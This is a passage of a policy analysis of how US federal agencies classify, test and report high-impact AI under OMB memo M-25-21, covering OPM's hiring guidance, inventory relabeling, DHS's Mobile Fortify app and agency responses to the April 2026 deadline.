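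On this view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work. The official's own review then justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, OPM wants the agency to treat the use as high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

OPM applied the test to common hiring tasks and concluded that four groups of uses are generally not high-impact:

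- drafting job announcements, position descriptions and interview questions
- supporting the evaluation of applicants, including résumé screening and candidate summaries
- checking a file for missing documents before a final offer
- analyzing completed hiring in the aggregate

Using AI to screen résumés avoids the high-impact label only if the official considers the whole application as well as the AI's summary, and justifies the result from the underlying record. If the AI recommends rejecting someone and the official's written reason only restates the AI's, the use is high-impact. Using AI to draft a job description is also high-impact if the official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review.

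The memo has limited authority. OPM wrote it in consultation with OMB, but says that the views are its own and that M-25-21 controls if the two documents conflict. Agencies must still make and document their own determinations. Other hiring laws, including veterans' preference and the rules on access for people with disabilities, continue to apply however a system is labeled.

OPM wrote it because it thinks agencies are too cautious. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that a personnel officer who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while someone else in the agency benefits from the faster process, so many people do nothing. Doing nothing has drawbacks too, since hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait. According to Starr, agencies too often assumed that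 any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

The complaint is fair for a tool that drafts job announcements. But Starr doesn't say how many agencies held back or what they would have built, and OPM has a stake in the answer because it is adding AI features to the hiring software it provides to agencies. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit anything. If agencies treat the label as a ban, OPM could correct that mistake without removing résumé screening from the high-impact category.

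Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still not count as high-impact. For example, he said that when agencies evaluate job applicants, a summary or recommendation about a candidate "pretty logically will have a pretty big bearing on an employment decision".

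OPM could correctly reply that influence isn't the test under the text of M-25-21. The more serious problem is that officials may not meet OPM's conditions. For a vacancy with 400 applicants, an official who spends ten minutes on each application needs about 67 hours, while one who spends a minute on each AI summary needs less than seven. Highlighting the relevant lines of a résumé, Starr's example, could speed up a full reading somewhat, but most of the potential time saving comes from skipping the reading that OPM says the official must still do.

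Some of OPM's own conditions seem to let officials rely on AI output without independently reviewing each application. For résumé screening, OPM asks agencies to establish accuracy "through sampling and quality assurance sufficient to support the official's reliance", so an official may rely on a summary because a sample of summaries was accurate. For AI that scores or ranks candidates, the certifying official may review how the AI reached a score "in summary form". These conditions may be sensible for a hiring office, but they look more like controls that a high-impact system would need than reasons the system isn't high-impact.

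Another problem is that an agency makes its determination from a documented workflow, often before anyone has used the tool, while OPM's test depends on what officials do once they use it. Under OPM's model wording for these determinations, the agency should revisit the decision if an audit finds that the review isn't working as described, but this helps only if someone carries out the audit.

Some agencies were careful without needing to be persuaded. ICE had just started using GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates when Homeland Security published its inventory in January 2026, and ICE labeled the tool high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but FedScoop could not establish whether it was the same tool.

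### An address, a risk score and a place in the queue

Homeland Security's inventory also included ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a Palantir tool that ICE officers use to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department acknowledged that ELITE is a type of system OMB presumes to be high-impact, but determined that it was not, saying its outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see".

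The department's reasoning is plausible if the only decision that matters is whom to arrest, since a tool that standardizes the format of addresses doesn't choose a target. But officers also decide which door to knock on, and the address is clearly a principal basis for that decision. If the AI takes an old address from a warrant, officers could confront the people who live there now.

If officers always check the address against the original record before they go, the department has a good case under OPM's test. Its published reason doesn't mention any such check.

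The PATTERN tool, which estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, has two entries in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory. Both list recidivism risk scores as the output, and both were classified as rights-impacting in 2024. Das and colleagues found that in 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Two offices could label the same model differently without either being wrong, because the definition applies to a use, and one office may study the scores while the other acts on them. But the labels here are the reverse of what one would expect, since the Bureau of Prisons holds the prisoners and the Office of Justice Programs mainly funds grants and research. M-25-21 also includes determinations related to recidivism in its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The Bureau may have a good explanation, but the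 entries don't contain one.

Das and colleagues found a similar pair at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2024 VA labeled two entries for Vivid ultrasound equipment as affecting both rights and safety. A year later the two entries listed identical outputs, but VA called only one entry high-impact. This difference is harder to explain than the one in the previous pair.

Triage tools raise a different problem because they affect people before anyone makes a final decision. Das and colleagues describe several at the Social Security Administration. One finds disability claims that are very likely to succeed so that staff can approve them quickly. Others flag claims where an error is likely so that staff look more closely. A person still decides every claim. Across the inventory, agencies classified almost half of their triage tools as high-impact.

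A tool's output is often the main basis for deciding which claims go first or get a second look, so the usual argument that a human has the final say may hold only for the award or denial itself. The agency then has to ask whether a claim's place in the queue has a significant effect. It surely does if a claimant with no income has to wait several more months, but not if the office clears its whole queue within the week.

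People whom the tool passes over are the hardest to protect. If a model that looks for wrongly denied claims misses one, no examiner sees the file, so no examiner can reject the model's advice. OMB's M-25-21 lists AI that "silently declines to take an action" among the ways that harm can arise, but that passage explains risk without widening the definition of high-impact AI.

### How many uses left the category

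Das and colleagues could follow 272 uses that were rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 into the 2025 inventory.

| Label in 2025 | Uses | Share of the 272 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | 84% |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 16 | 6% |
| Not high-impact | 28 | 10% |

Forty-four uses, about one in six, left the top category. Agencies did not have to explain the 28 that went directly to "not high-impact", and they gave no explanation for 18 of those, including all of VA's. The count of 44 does not subtract any uses that moved into the top category. Of another 1,045 uses that were outside that category in 2024, 902 became "not high-impact", and any that agencies moved up would be among the remaining 143.

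FedScoop reports that the top category's share of the whole inventory fell from roughly 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025. The share fell because the inventory grew faster than the category, which grew from around 340 uses to around 430.

NASA's hundreds of newly reported entries account for a good part of the fall in the high-impact share, since only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. NASA initially identified three others as potentially high-impact but decided after assessment that they didn't meet the criteria. Without NASA, the 2025 share is nearly 14%. Returning all 44 entries that left the top category would add only about one more percentage point. The fall in the share is therefore poor evidence of how agencies apply the definition, and the changes to individual labels are better evidence.

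The label "presumed high-impact but determined not" covers 110 uses across the government. In January 2026, by FedScoop's count, the Department of Homeland Security had 51 active uses classified as high-impact, 46 with this label, and 108 classified as not high-impact. The department had therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 uses that were high-impact or presumed to be.

Agencies must justify each use of this label, and they did so for 109 of the 110 uses. Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among these justifications. For all 32 of its uses, the Justice Department gave a one-sentence justification that negated OMB's definition: the use "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, whose outputs the department described identically in 2024, when the system was classified as rights-impacting.

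Other agencies wrote more, but not all of it was relevant. Customs and Border Protection noted that its face matching for airline check-in was optional for travelers, which matters for consent but doesn't show what the decision is based on. In several entries, the Energy Department wrote that the system was still in development and that its impact "has not been determined", which doesn't rebut the presumption either.

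The Justice Department may have 32 longer memos in its files. Short public summaries are normal, and a department can reasonably describe similar tools in similar words. But readers can't tell from the sentence whether an official studied each system or pasted the same text down a column. The sentence also would not satisfy OPM, which asks the official in its model wording to describe the specific facts of the workflow.

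Quite a few of the 44 departures from the category could be correct. OMB had taken some purposes off the list. In 2024 it had also presumed that any significant influence was enough for a use to qualify, so some agencies probably applied the old label to tools that never met the definition and corrected this a year later. Some systems will also have changed. Some of the 228 uses that stayed in the category may not belong there.

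However, the conflicting labels for PATTERN and the ultrasound equipment suggest that at least some classifications are wrong, though they don't show in which direction. Any precise figure for the share of correct changes would be a guess, because the public record gives no reason for 18 of the 44 (41%). Most of the rest have a stated reason, but readers can't test one that only repeats the definition.

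Two or three reviewers with no stake in the 44 systems could go through the agencies' files in a few weeks. For each system, they would need to know what it outputs, what else the official sees, and how often the official disagrees with the output. OMB can already request the documents for uses on the presumed high-impact list, but there may be no document to request for a use that an agency moved straight to "not high-impact".

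## Testing and impact assessment in practice

When an agency labels a system high-impact, it must follow the seven minimum practices, and the public learns about them from nine fields on OMB's inventory form. Seven are multiple-choice questions, one is a free-text box about the system's potential impacts, and one is a checklist of ways to gather feedback. None of the nine fields is for reporting a test result, an error rate or the standard the system had to meet.

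### What the memo requires and what agencies report

| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | Question on the 2025 form | What a "yes" leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Testing and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes | Has the agency tested the use case? | The sample, the error rate, and whether the system did well |
| Impact assessment | A seven-part document that the agency updates over the system's life | Has the agency completed one? (The free-text box also asks about impacts and how the agency identified them.) | The costs, the schedule for reassessment, and who accepted the risk |
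| Independent review | A reviewer who did not help develop the system identifies concerns and gaps | Has the agency conducted a review? | What the reviewer objected to, and whether anything changed |
| Monitoring | Testing and periodic human review, designed to detect changes in the system or its setting | Is there a process for monitoring? | Whether anyone has used the process, and what they found |
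| Operator training | Periodic training on the particular system, plus assessment and oversight of the operators | Has the agency established training? | How many operators took it, and what they learned about overruling the AI |

Some of the loss begins in the OMB memo, which requires a test but not a passing result. Agencies need a plan to stop using high-impact AI that isn't performing at "an appropriate level", but they decide what level is appropriate.

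Two agencies can both truthfully report that they tested their fraud models before deployment, even if one model wrongly flags far more people than the other. Suppose one model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 honest claimants and the other flags 1 in 20. If each agency had a million honest claimants a year, the first model would put 1,000 innocent people under suspicion and the second 50,000.

The answer on independent review has the same weakness, because the form records only that a review took place. The answer is "yes" whether the reviewer wrote "no concerns" or four pages on why the agency shouldn't launch the system.

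Agencies have to put the AI impact assessment in writing, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish it. The OMB form has a field for a link to the system's privacy impact assessment, an older kind of document about personal data, but none for the AI impact assessment, so an agency that wanted to publish one would have to do it elsewhere.

A form that asks for so little detail can be defended. OMB can compare hundreds of multiple-choice answers quickly, and agencies must be prepared to report more on the practices in periodic reviews or whenever OMB asks. A "yes" also puts the agency on record, so an auditor who later finds no test can show that the answer was false. But this deters careless answers only if agencies expect someone to check.

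Of the 445 high-impact uses that Government Executive counted in the 2025 inventory, about half, 227, were fully deployed and so owed answers.

### Blank answers, and what Veterans Affairs proved by filling them in

Das and colleagues found that 102 of those 227 entries (44.9%) left the question about potential impacts blank. VA accounted for 94 of the blanks. Across all other agencies, about 8 of 133 entries (6%) left it blank. The 44.9% figure therefore mainly reflects one department's file in April 2026 and does not represent the government's typical performance.

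The figure for operator training is worse, and VA accounts for less of the shortfall. Only 18.1% of the entries reported that the agency had established training, and most of these came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Social Security Administration. VA left this question blank in all its entries, but the share without VA is still only about 31%, partly because every Justice Department entry reported that training was in progress. These systems were already in full use, so Justice staff were acting on AI outputs before the department had finished training them.

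Even the entries that reported training didn't describe what operators learned about interpreting or rejecting an output. In its 2024 entry for Nediser, a radiology tool, VA compared the tool to "a Radiology resident" whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews. A reader could tell who was supposed to catch a mistake, and with what expertise. In 2025, VA wrote only that the tool "always requires human in the loop".

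According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, VA quietly posted a corrected inventory in April 2026. The department had filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. The total of 94 matches the number of blanks that Das and colleagues had counted.

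The new answers prove that VA could produce an answer for each use and was willing to stand behind it in public. They are weak evidence about the tests themselves, because at least three different histories would have left the same record:

1. VA had tested and assessed the systems long before and hadn't entered the answers.
2. VA did much of the work in early 2026, to meet the deadline.
3. VA filled in the form without doing all of the work.

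The first possibility is quite plausible. Agencies had been working under similar rules since March 2024. Medical AI of this kind also often goes through Food and Drug Administration review before a hospital can use it, so some testing has probably been done, although it may not show how well a tool works on VA patients. Agencies also sometimes leave blanks for work they have finished. Of the 26 linked uses that had to report on an impact assessment in both 2024 and 2025, nine had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025.

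The second history would not be scandalous either, because M-25-21 applies to AI that agencies were already using, and they cannot do pre-deployment testing on systems deployed years ago. But if VA did everything between late January and early April, it completed nearly two impact assessments every working day. A department with many clinical teams could manage that if each team assessed its own tool, but a small central office could do it only by copying text from one assessment to another.

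The files would make it fairly easy to tell these histories apart. Each assessment should carry the signature of the official who accepted the risk, and a real test leaves a data set, a result and usually an email or two about problems. An auditor who drew 20 of the 90 files at random could learn more in a month than outsiders can from the entire inventory.

### Signs of paper compliance

Outsiders cannot see whether an agency did the work its documents and answers describe, but some patterns suggest that it complied only on paper.

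In many Justice Department entries, covering different kinds of systems, the answer to every safeguard question was that the person responsible "relied on DOJ AI governance practices to evaluate impacts and risks". This may be true in every case, but a transcription tool and a system that searches for suspects have different potential impacts, and an official who had identified them would probably have written something specific to the system.

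**Procedures instead of findings.** The Justice sentence has this problem too, since it names the practices the department used to evaluate the risks but not the risks themselves. Das and colleagues found better and worse examples elsewhere. One entry said errors went to a "manual resolution queue", which at least indicates who deals with them. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was more candid about its Passenger Security Assessment Model, acknowledging false positives and negatives and writing that bias might fall disproportionately on certain types of travelers. But it didn't explain who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed one.

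Testing and impact assessment sometimes come after the decision they should inform. ICE was already using its résumé-screening tool when it wrote, in the January 2026 inventory, that it would identify the tool's potential impacts during the impact assessment. FedScoop reported that pre-deployment testing was still under way. An assessment done after launch can lead to repairs, but it is less likely to end a tool's use because staff already depend on the tool and managers have announced it.

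If a department tests dozens of systems and never delays, modifies or rejects one because of a test, then either it chooses its systems extremely well or its tests are too easy. Readers can't see this pattern in the inventory, because agencies don't have to say why they retired a use case.

The first two patterns are the weakest evidence. People filling in forms copy text even when they have done the work, and lawyers tend to prefer approved wording to new wording. Weak documentation is also not limited to government. Das and colleagues cite a study of 32,111 model cards (the summaries that AI developers publish with their models), which found that developers were least likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation.

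NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but its updated inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as not completed. The spokesperson overstated the safeguards, and an outsider could catch the contradiction only because NASA had openly reported the unfinished work.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a face, an identity document or a set of fingerprints. The app sends the image to CBP, whose systems compare it with stored records and return possible matches with biographical details. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that officers had used it on protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

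ICE labels the app high-impact, so there is no dispute about whether the safeguards apply. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for January 2026, the agency gave May 20, 2025 as the date the app became operational. Eight months after that date, it reported all of these as in progress:

- pre-deployment testing
- the impact assessment
- the independent review
- the monitoring protocols
- the fail-safe
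- the appeal process
- feedback from users

ICE wrote that the impact assessment would identify potential impacts. Its answer about training was "Development of monitoring protocols is in-progess", the same answer, including the typo, that it had given about monitoring. ICE may have been careless, or whoever built the menu may have made the mistake, since the answer begins with a letter, like a preset menu option. In January, the public record contained no real answer about training for officers who were using the app on the street.

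In another entry, DHS lists a tool from the vendor NexisXplore as operational since January 2025 and gives the same "in-progress" answers on testing, assessment and review, so it did not treat Mobile Fortify as a special case.

It is not clear that ICE had broken OMB's rules by January. M-25-21 requires agencies to complete an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and ICE deployed the app 47 days after OMB issued the memo. But the memo also gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the practices. Until April 3, 2026, ICE could argue that nothing was due yet. Under that reading, the word "before" would have no effect on systems deployed during the first year. OMB seems unlikely to have wanted that, but the memo doesn't rule out the reading.

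The privacy review was also limited. According to the trade news site Biometric Update, the department treated a privacy threshold analysis, a short screening document, as sufficient to deploy and expand the app. Under the department's own policy, a mobile app that collects biometric data and location would normally need a full privacy impact assessment. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats said in a fact sheet that ICE officers received the app while it was still in beta testing. They were promoting a bill to restrict the app, so they are not neutral, but their claim is consistent with ICE's own answer about testing.

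#### What a useful test would have to measure

ICE wrote that it doesn't own the matching models and did not train, test or evaluate them. CBP operates them, using technology from the vendor NEC. CBP has a separate entry for the app. A "yes" on testing in that entry could mean that somebody had tested the matching software on clear photographs, which would reveal little about how well it works on a picture that an officer takes at night of a person who is turning away.

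The size of the collection matters too. Suppose that the software has a probability *f* of wrongly matching two different people's faces, and that it compares a new photograph with *N* stored images. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a person who isn't in the collection is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

Bloomberg reported that the databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images. With that many images, the chance of a false match is about 70% even if *f* is as low as one in a billion. It falls to about 1% if *f* is one in 100 billion.

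These error rates are invented, and the real system may search a much smaller group of images or apply a stricter threshold to large searches. The comparisons also aren't independent, since the collection holds several pictures of many people. But the example shows why it isn't enough to ask whether the agency has tested the app. It also matters how often the app returns a wrong match at the threshold and collection size that officers actually use, and what they do next. M-24-10 explicitly required agencies to compare error rates across demographic groups, but M-25-21 doesn't, so even a complete test under the current memo might leave out that comparison.

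#### After the July 2026 update

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop found that the department had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses. A version dated June 12, evidently the same file, still listed Mobile Fortify as deployed and high-impact, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE now answered the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no monitoring results or performance rate. According to the entry, ICE still neither tested nor evaluated the matching models.

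ICE kept using the app under the same label, and at least one safeguard went from unfinished to finished on the form. Neither news outlet reported whether ICE had also completed the impact assessment, the fail-safe and the appeal process. If it had, ICE would have eventually done what OMB required, at least formally, after more than a year of using the app on people. That would not show that the assessment could have led to any decision other than continuing to use the app.

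The department has since loosened some of its internal checks. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." The chief privacy officer, who used to be responsible for ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, now only has to ensure that it complies with them.

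His criticism is strongest for the department's own rules, such as its ban on improper large-scale tracking of individuals. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the CAIO can't use the directive to excuse Mobile Fortify from OMB's testing duty without the written, system-specific risk assessment that OMB requires for a waiver.

### Audits that looked past the form

EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information. In that inventory, ICE reported all of Mobile Fortify's safeguards as unfinished. GAO's finding may well be correct, because GAO was checking whether the information was there and "in progress" is an answer, but it does not show whether any system works.

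Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged the department's record much more harshly in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*. They argued that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public can't assess the risks of particular systems from what the department publishes. The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because an agency can fill in its inventory fields and still give readers almost no information to judge its systems by.

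GAO went further in *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024), investigating two cybersecurity entries in the department's AI inventory and finding that one was not AI. For the AI use it assessed in detail, GAO found that DHS had not ensured that the data used to develop it was reliable. No answer on OMB's current form would have exposed that problem, because OMB asks agencies to describe their data, which they can do even if the data is unreliable.

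This is only one system, and GAO chose it from a single field, so it can't support an estimate of how often testing falls short. It does show what a substantive audit involves and that such an audit can find problems.

The department's inspector general has looked mainly at how DHS governs its AI. Biometric Update reports that the inspector general credited DHS with issuing AI guidance, appointing a CAIO and setting up working groups, but warned that without proper ongoing governance its AI was more likely to infringe on people's safety and rights. A governance audit checks whether someone is in charge of testing, so a department could do well on it with a model that misidentifies people, or badly with a model that works.

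A better audit would start with a handful of deployed systems. For each one, the auditor could ask for the test data, rerun the test if possible, and compare the result with what the agency knew when it signed off. The auditor would also need to watch operators at work for a day or two, because the test of a face-matching app doesn't include the officer who glances at the screen and decides what to do. This would take perhaps months per system, and few inspectors general have staff who can do it. Still, auditing ten systems this way would reveal more about how agencies carry out the testing duty than another count of blank fields.

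### The argument from secrecy

An agency can reply that it has tested its system but that publishing the results would be irresponsible. If ICE released the lighting conditions or camera angles at which Mobile Fortify fails, people could use that information to avoid identification. Similarly, claimants who knew what a fraud model misses could use that knowledge to cheat. Some test results may also contain a vendor's trade secrets or patients' data.

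The reply is valid but limited. It means that a one-word answer does not show that an agency has no test in its files.

It doesn't justify the present form, though. OMB lets agencies withhold only the details they can't lawfully or safely release, and requires them to publish the rest. For most systems, an agency could give the date of the test, who ran it, the number of cases, and whether the system met a standard the agency had set beforehand. None of that would help anyone evade a face search. If even the error rate is sensitive, GAO or an inspector general could see it and publish a judgment on whether the test was adequate.

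Agencies have also overused their power to withhold AI uses from their public inventories. EconoTimes reports that an earlier inspector general's audit found 66 AI uses that DHS had listed in its internal inventory but left out of its public one without a formal justification.

Secrecy can't explain an answer of "in progress" either, because an agency that gives this answer has already disclosed the most embarrassing fact about the test, that it isn't finished.

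DHS has shown that it can publish more. Its 2024 inventory included several technical metrics, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that the department documented in detail how it was reducing the risks for 24 of its 29 high-risk uses. Alongside the inventory, DHS (2024) published a separate account of how it managed risk in two immigration enforcement uses, which it chose because of significant public interest. Immigration enforcement is among the most sensitive civilian uses of AI, and the department judged that it could explain its safeguards there without revealing too much.

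## What agencies did when the deadline came

OMB's memo required agencies to stop any high-impact AI use that did not meet the seven minimum practices by April 3, 2026. Few federal AI rules have such a clear consequence, so the deadline is a rough test of what agencies do when they find it hard to comply but don't want to stop.

The deadline is only a rough test because every agency faced the same date, which leaves no comparison group. Also, nearly all the evidence comes from what agencies wrote in their inventories or told reporters.

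### The ways out and what each one costs

Suppose it is late March and the benefits agency hasn't tested the fraud model it is running. The program manager could still rush a test through. If that isn't possible, the manager has four lawful alternatives, but could also do nothing and miss the deadline.

| Way out | What it takes | Does the model keep running? | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|---|
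| Waiver | A written risk assessment of that system; a decision by the CAIO, who can't delegate it; a report to OMB within 30 days; renewal every year | Yes | A summary with the reasons |
| Pilot | Limited scale and duration; certification by the CAIO; a chance for people to opt out, when possible; the safeguards, where practicable | Yes, on a small scale | The word "pilot" in the inventory |
| Reclassification | A written determination by an official, who notifies the CAIO | Yes | A summary with the reasons, if the use is on OMB's presumed list |
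| Retirement | Doing the work another way | No | The word "retired" in the next inventory |
| Missing the date | Nothing at first | Yes, in breach of the memo | Blank or unfinished answers |

A waiver takes the most paperwork. The CAIO has to find that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The risk of an untested fraud model is hard to assess without knowing how often it is wrong, so a waiver from testing requires some of the work it is meant to save. The CAIO is then personally responsible for a decision that OMB and the public can read. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

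Pilot status is easier to claim because OMB doesn't define "limited", and the public inventory doesn't show whether the CAIO certified anything. But the exemption covers pilots for "a proposed AI use case", which fits a tool the agency is trying out better than one it has already adopted.

Reclassifying a model removes all seven duties at once and lets the agency keep using it. This takes one document, and the official only has to conclude that the model's output is not a principal basis for a decision. Retiring the model takes even less paperwork, but the office loses the tool. An agency that misses the deadline faces no consequences until somebody objects.

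Given these burdens, one would expect agencies to reclassify most often and to miss the deadline almost as often. They would retire tools that nobody would miss, occasionally use pilot status, and rarely grant a waiver. This prediction is easier to make in hindsight, and it leaves out agencies that finish the work on time.

### What 28 agencies reported

FedScoop asked 28 agencies in April what they had done. The largest group of systems it could count was at Veterans Affairs, which answered the safeguard questions for 90 high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment.

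The Labor Department gave the answer the memo was written to produce, saying that it had no active uses that broke the rules and had "paused or discontinued" any that fell short. Outsiders can't check this, because Labor didn't name the systems and its earlier inventory had no risk labels. The statement would also be true if Labor had never had to stop anything. Labor's new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

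NASA likewise said it had removed the uses that didn't meet the requirements. Its one remaining high-impact use hadn't finished independent review, so under the memo NASA should also have stopped that use or waived the review.

The State Department told FedScoop that it had decommissioned nothing, although its inventory showed that it had retired a high-impact pilot since the start of the year. The department may not count ending a pilot as a decommissioning. Its other two high-impact uses met some of the requirements, but neither inventory entry had information about appeals.

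The General Services Administration also said it did not have to end any use. Its inventory doesn't sort uses by risk, so readers can't tell which ones had to meet the deadline.

Two agencies relabeled high-impact AI uses as not high-impact. The Energy Department's inventory had two deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the department relabeled both. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabeled a records-management system. EPA's one deployed high-impact use had still not met all the requirements, and the agency said it was "coordinating across internal offices" to confirm the status of its AI.

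These label changes may well be correct. An assistant that drafts emails and summarizes documents is rarely the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and Oak Ridge may have been overcautious when it first chose the label. If so, the deadline was useful because it led someone to recheck a wrong label. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because staff can use it to build their own AI tools, and one of those could be high-impact even if the software itself is not.

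At least five departments had neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. They may have met the deadline and been slow to publish the results. But Homeland Security had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and in January it had described the safeguards for several deployed ones as unfinished. Delays therefore probably affected more systems than the label changes and retirements FedScoop found combined.

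Homeland Security had a partial excuse, because it had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, after a 43-day shutdown the previous fall. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since "people knew this deadline was coming up." Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. Both have a point. Under the memo, a department too short-staffed to finish the safeguards could also have switched the tools off until it had the staff.

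### The missing waivers

Most agencies didn't mention waivers. The only waiver FedScoop described was at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the entry, the Energy Department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review and told OMB. But the department had labeled the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver.

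A waiver leaves a fuller public record than any other way out of a required practice, because the agency has to name the practice it is skipping and give its reasons. The lack of waivers is therefore not good news. NASA and EPA each had a high-impact use with an unfinished safeguard, the situation waivers exist for, but FedScoop reported no waiver for either. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach, and thinks they could show how risk management is going.

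The prediction was right about waivers and roughly right about lateness, but less accurate about reclassification. In FedScoop's survey, agencies retired five identifiable high-impact uses (four at VA and one at State) and lowered the label on three.

One reason may be that most of the relabeling had already happened. The 2025 inventory listed 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not". An official who saw the deadline coming had a year to change a label, and the change would have looked less evasive in January than in the first week of April. Not all of the 110 were responses to the deadline, though, and some never belonged in the high-impact category. The April numbers are also so small that a single department could reverse the order.

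The survey doesn't include tools that agencies never listed. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, so it had nothing to waive or retire, but it had left its fraud-detection pilot off the inventory. Bracken reports that the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for the pilot in January, and in July the agency said it was expanding its work with the company. It may have omitted the pilot by mistake, but the effect was the same as if it had chosen the easiest way to avoid the requirements.

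### Homeland Security's revisions in July

Homeland Security filled in most of its missing safeguard answers in July 2026. FedScoop compared the new file with January's and found that the department had also changed the status of several systems.

| System | Change | Reason in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None |
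| Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | It works as an advanced search function |
| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed to pilot | None |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | Retired | None reported |
| ICE's résumé-screening tool | Retired | None reported |
| The Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine | Raised to high-impact | None |

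When Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded its identity tool, it also erased the answers it had given about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it."

OMB's form allows the erasure because it requires those answers only for deployed high-impact uses. The missing reason is more serious, because CBP did not comply with M-25-21 unless it published a reason elsewhere or had legal grounds to withhold it.

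It is also unclear what CBP gained from the downgrade. If it had finished the safeguards, the downgrade spared it only later upkeep such as monitoring and retraining. CBP may have decided that the old label was wrong, but then it could easily have explained the change in one sentence and left the old answers in place.

For the Consular Consolidated Database, the department gives a reason that readers can dispute, whereas the CBP entry gives none. Immigration officers use the database, which detects fraud with face recognition, when they screen visa applications. The department says that it only helps officers search applicants' data and is not a principal basis for any decision. A reader could question that by asking, for instance, what happens to an applicant whose face matches somebody else's record.

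ICE had been operating its license-plate tool since September 2025. In January it answered that all of the tool's safeguards were in progress. By July it had relabeled the tool as a pilot and deleted those answers.

The tool fits the conditions for a pilot poorly, at least on the public record. It had been running for months as an ordinary deployed system, so it was hardly a "proposed" use. Drivers can't easily opt out of having their plates read, although OMB requires an opt-out only "when possible". ICE may have limited the tool to a few offices, set an end date and had the CAIO certify the smaller version, which would be a proper use of the exemption and would reduce the number of people affected. If ICE changed only the word in the inventory, it avoided the requirement without reducing the risk. The entry gives no scale, end date or certification, so it doesn't show which happened.

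The retirement of the Hurricane Score looks more like the rule working as intended. ICE had used the model since February 2019 to score people from one to five on their risk of evading the authorities. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. A deadline can help in such cases by making an office decide whether an old model is worth testing, when it would otherwise keep the model running out of habit. Sometimes the model isn't worth testing, which could also explain VA's four withdrawals.

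FedScoop reported no explanation from ICE for retiring the Hurricane Score. The contract may have ended, or a newer tool may have replaced it. In September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud in advance, according to Wilkinson. Nothing published connects this contract to the Hurricane Score. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI the company uses against the department's rules. An agency can retire one model and keep predicting people's behavior with another, so a retirement reduces risk only if the tool isn't replaced.

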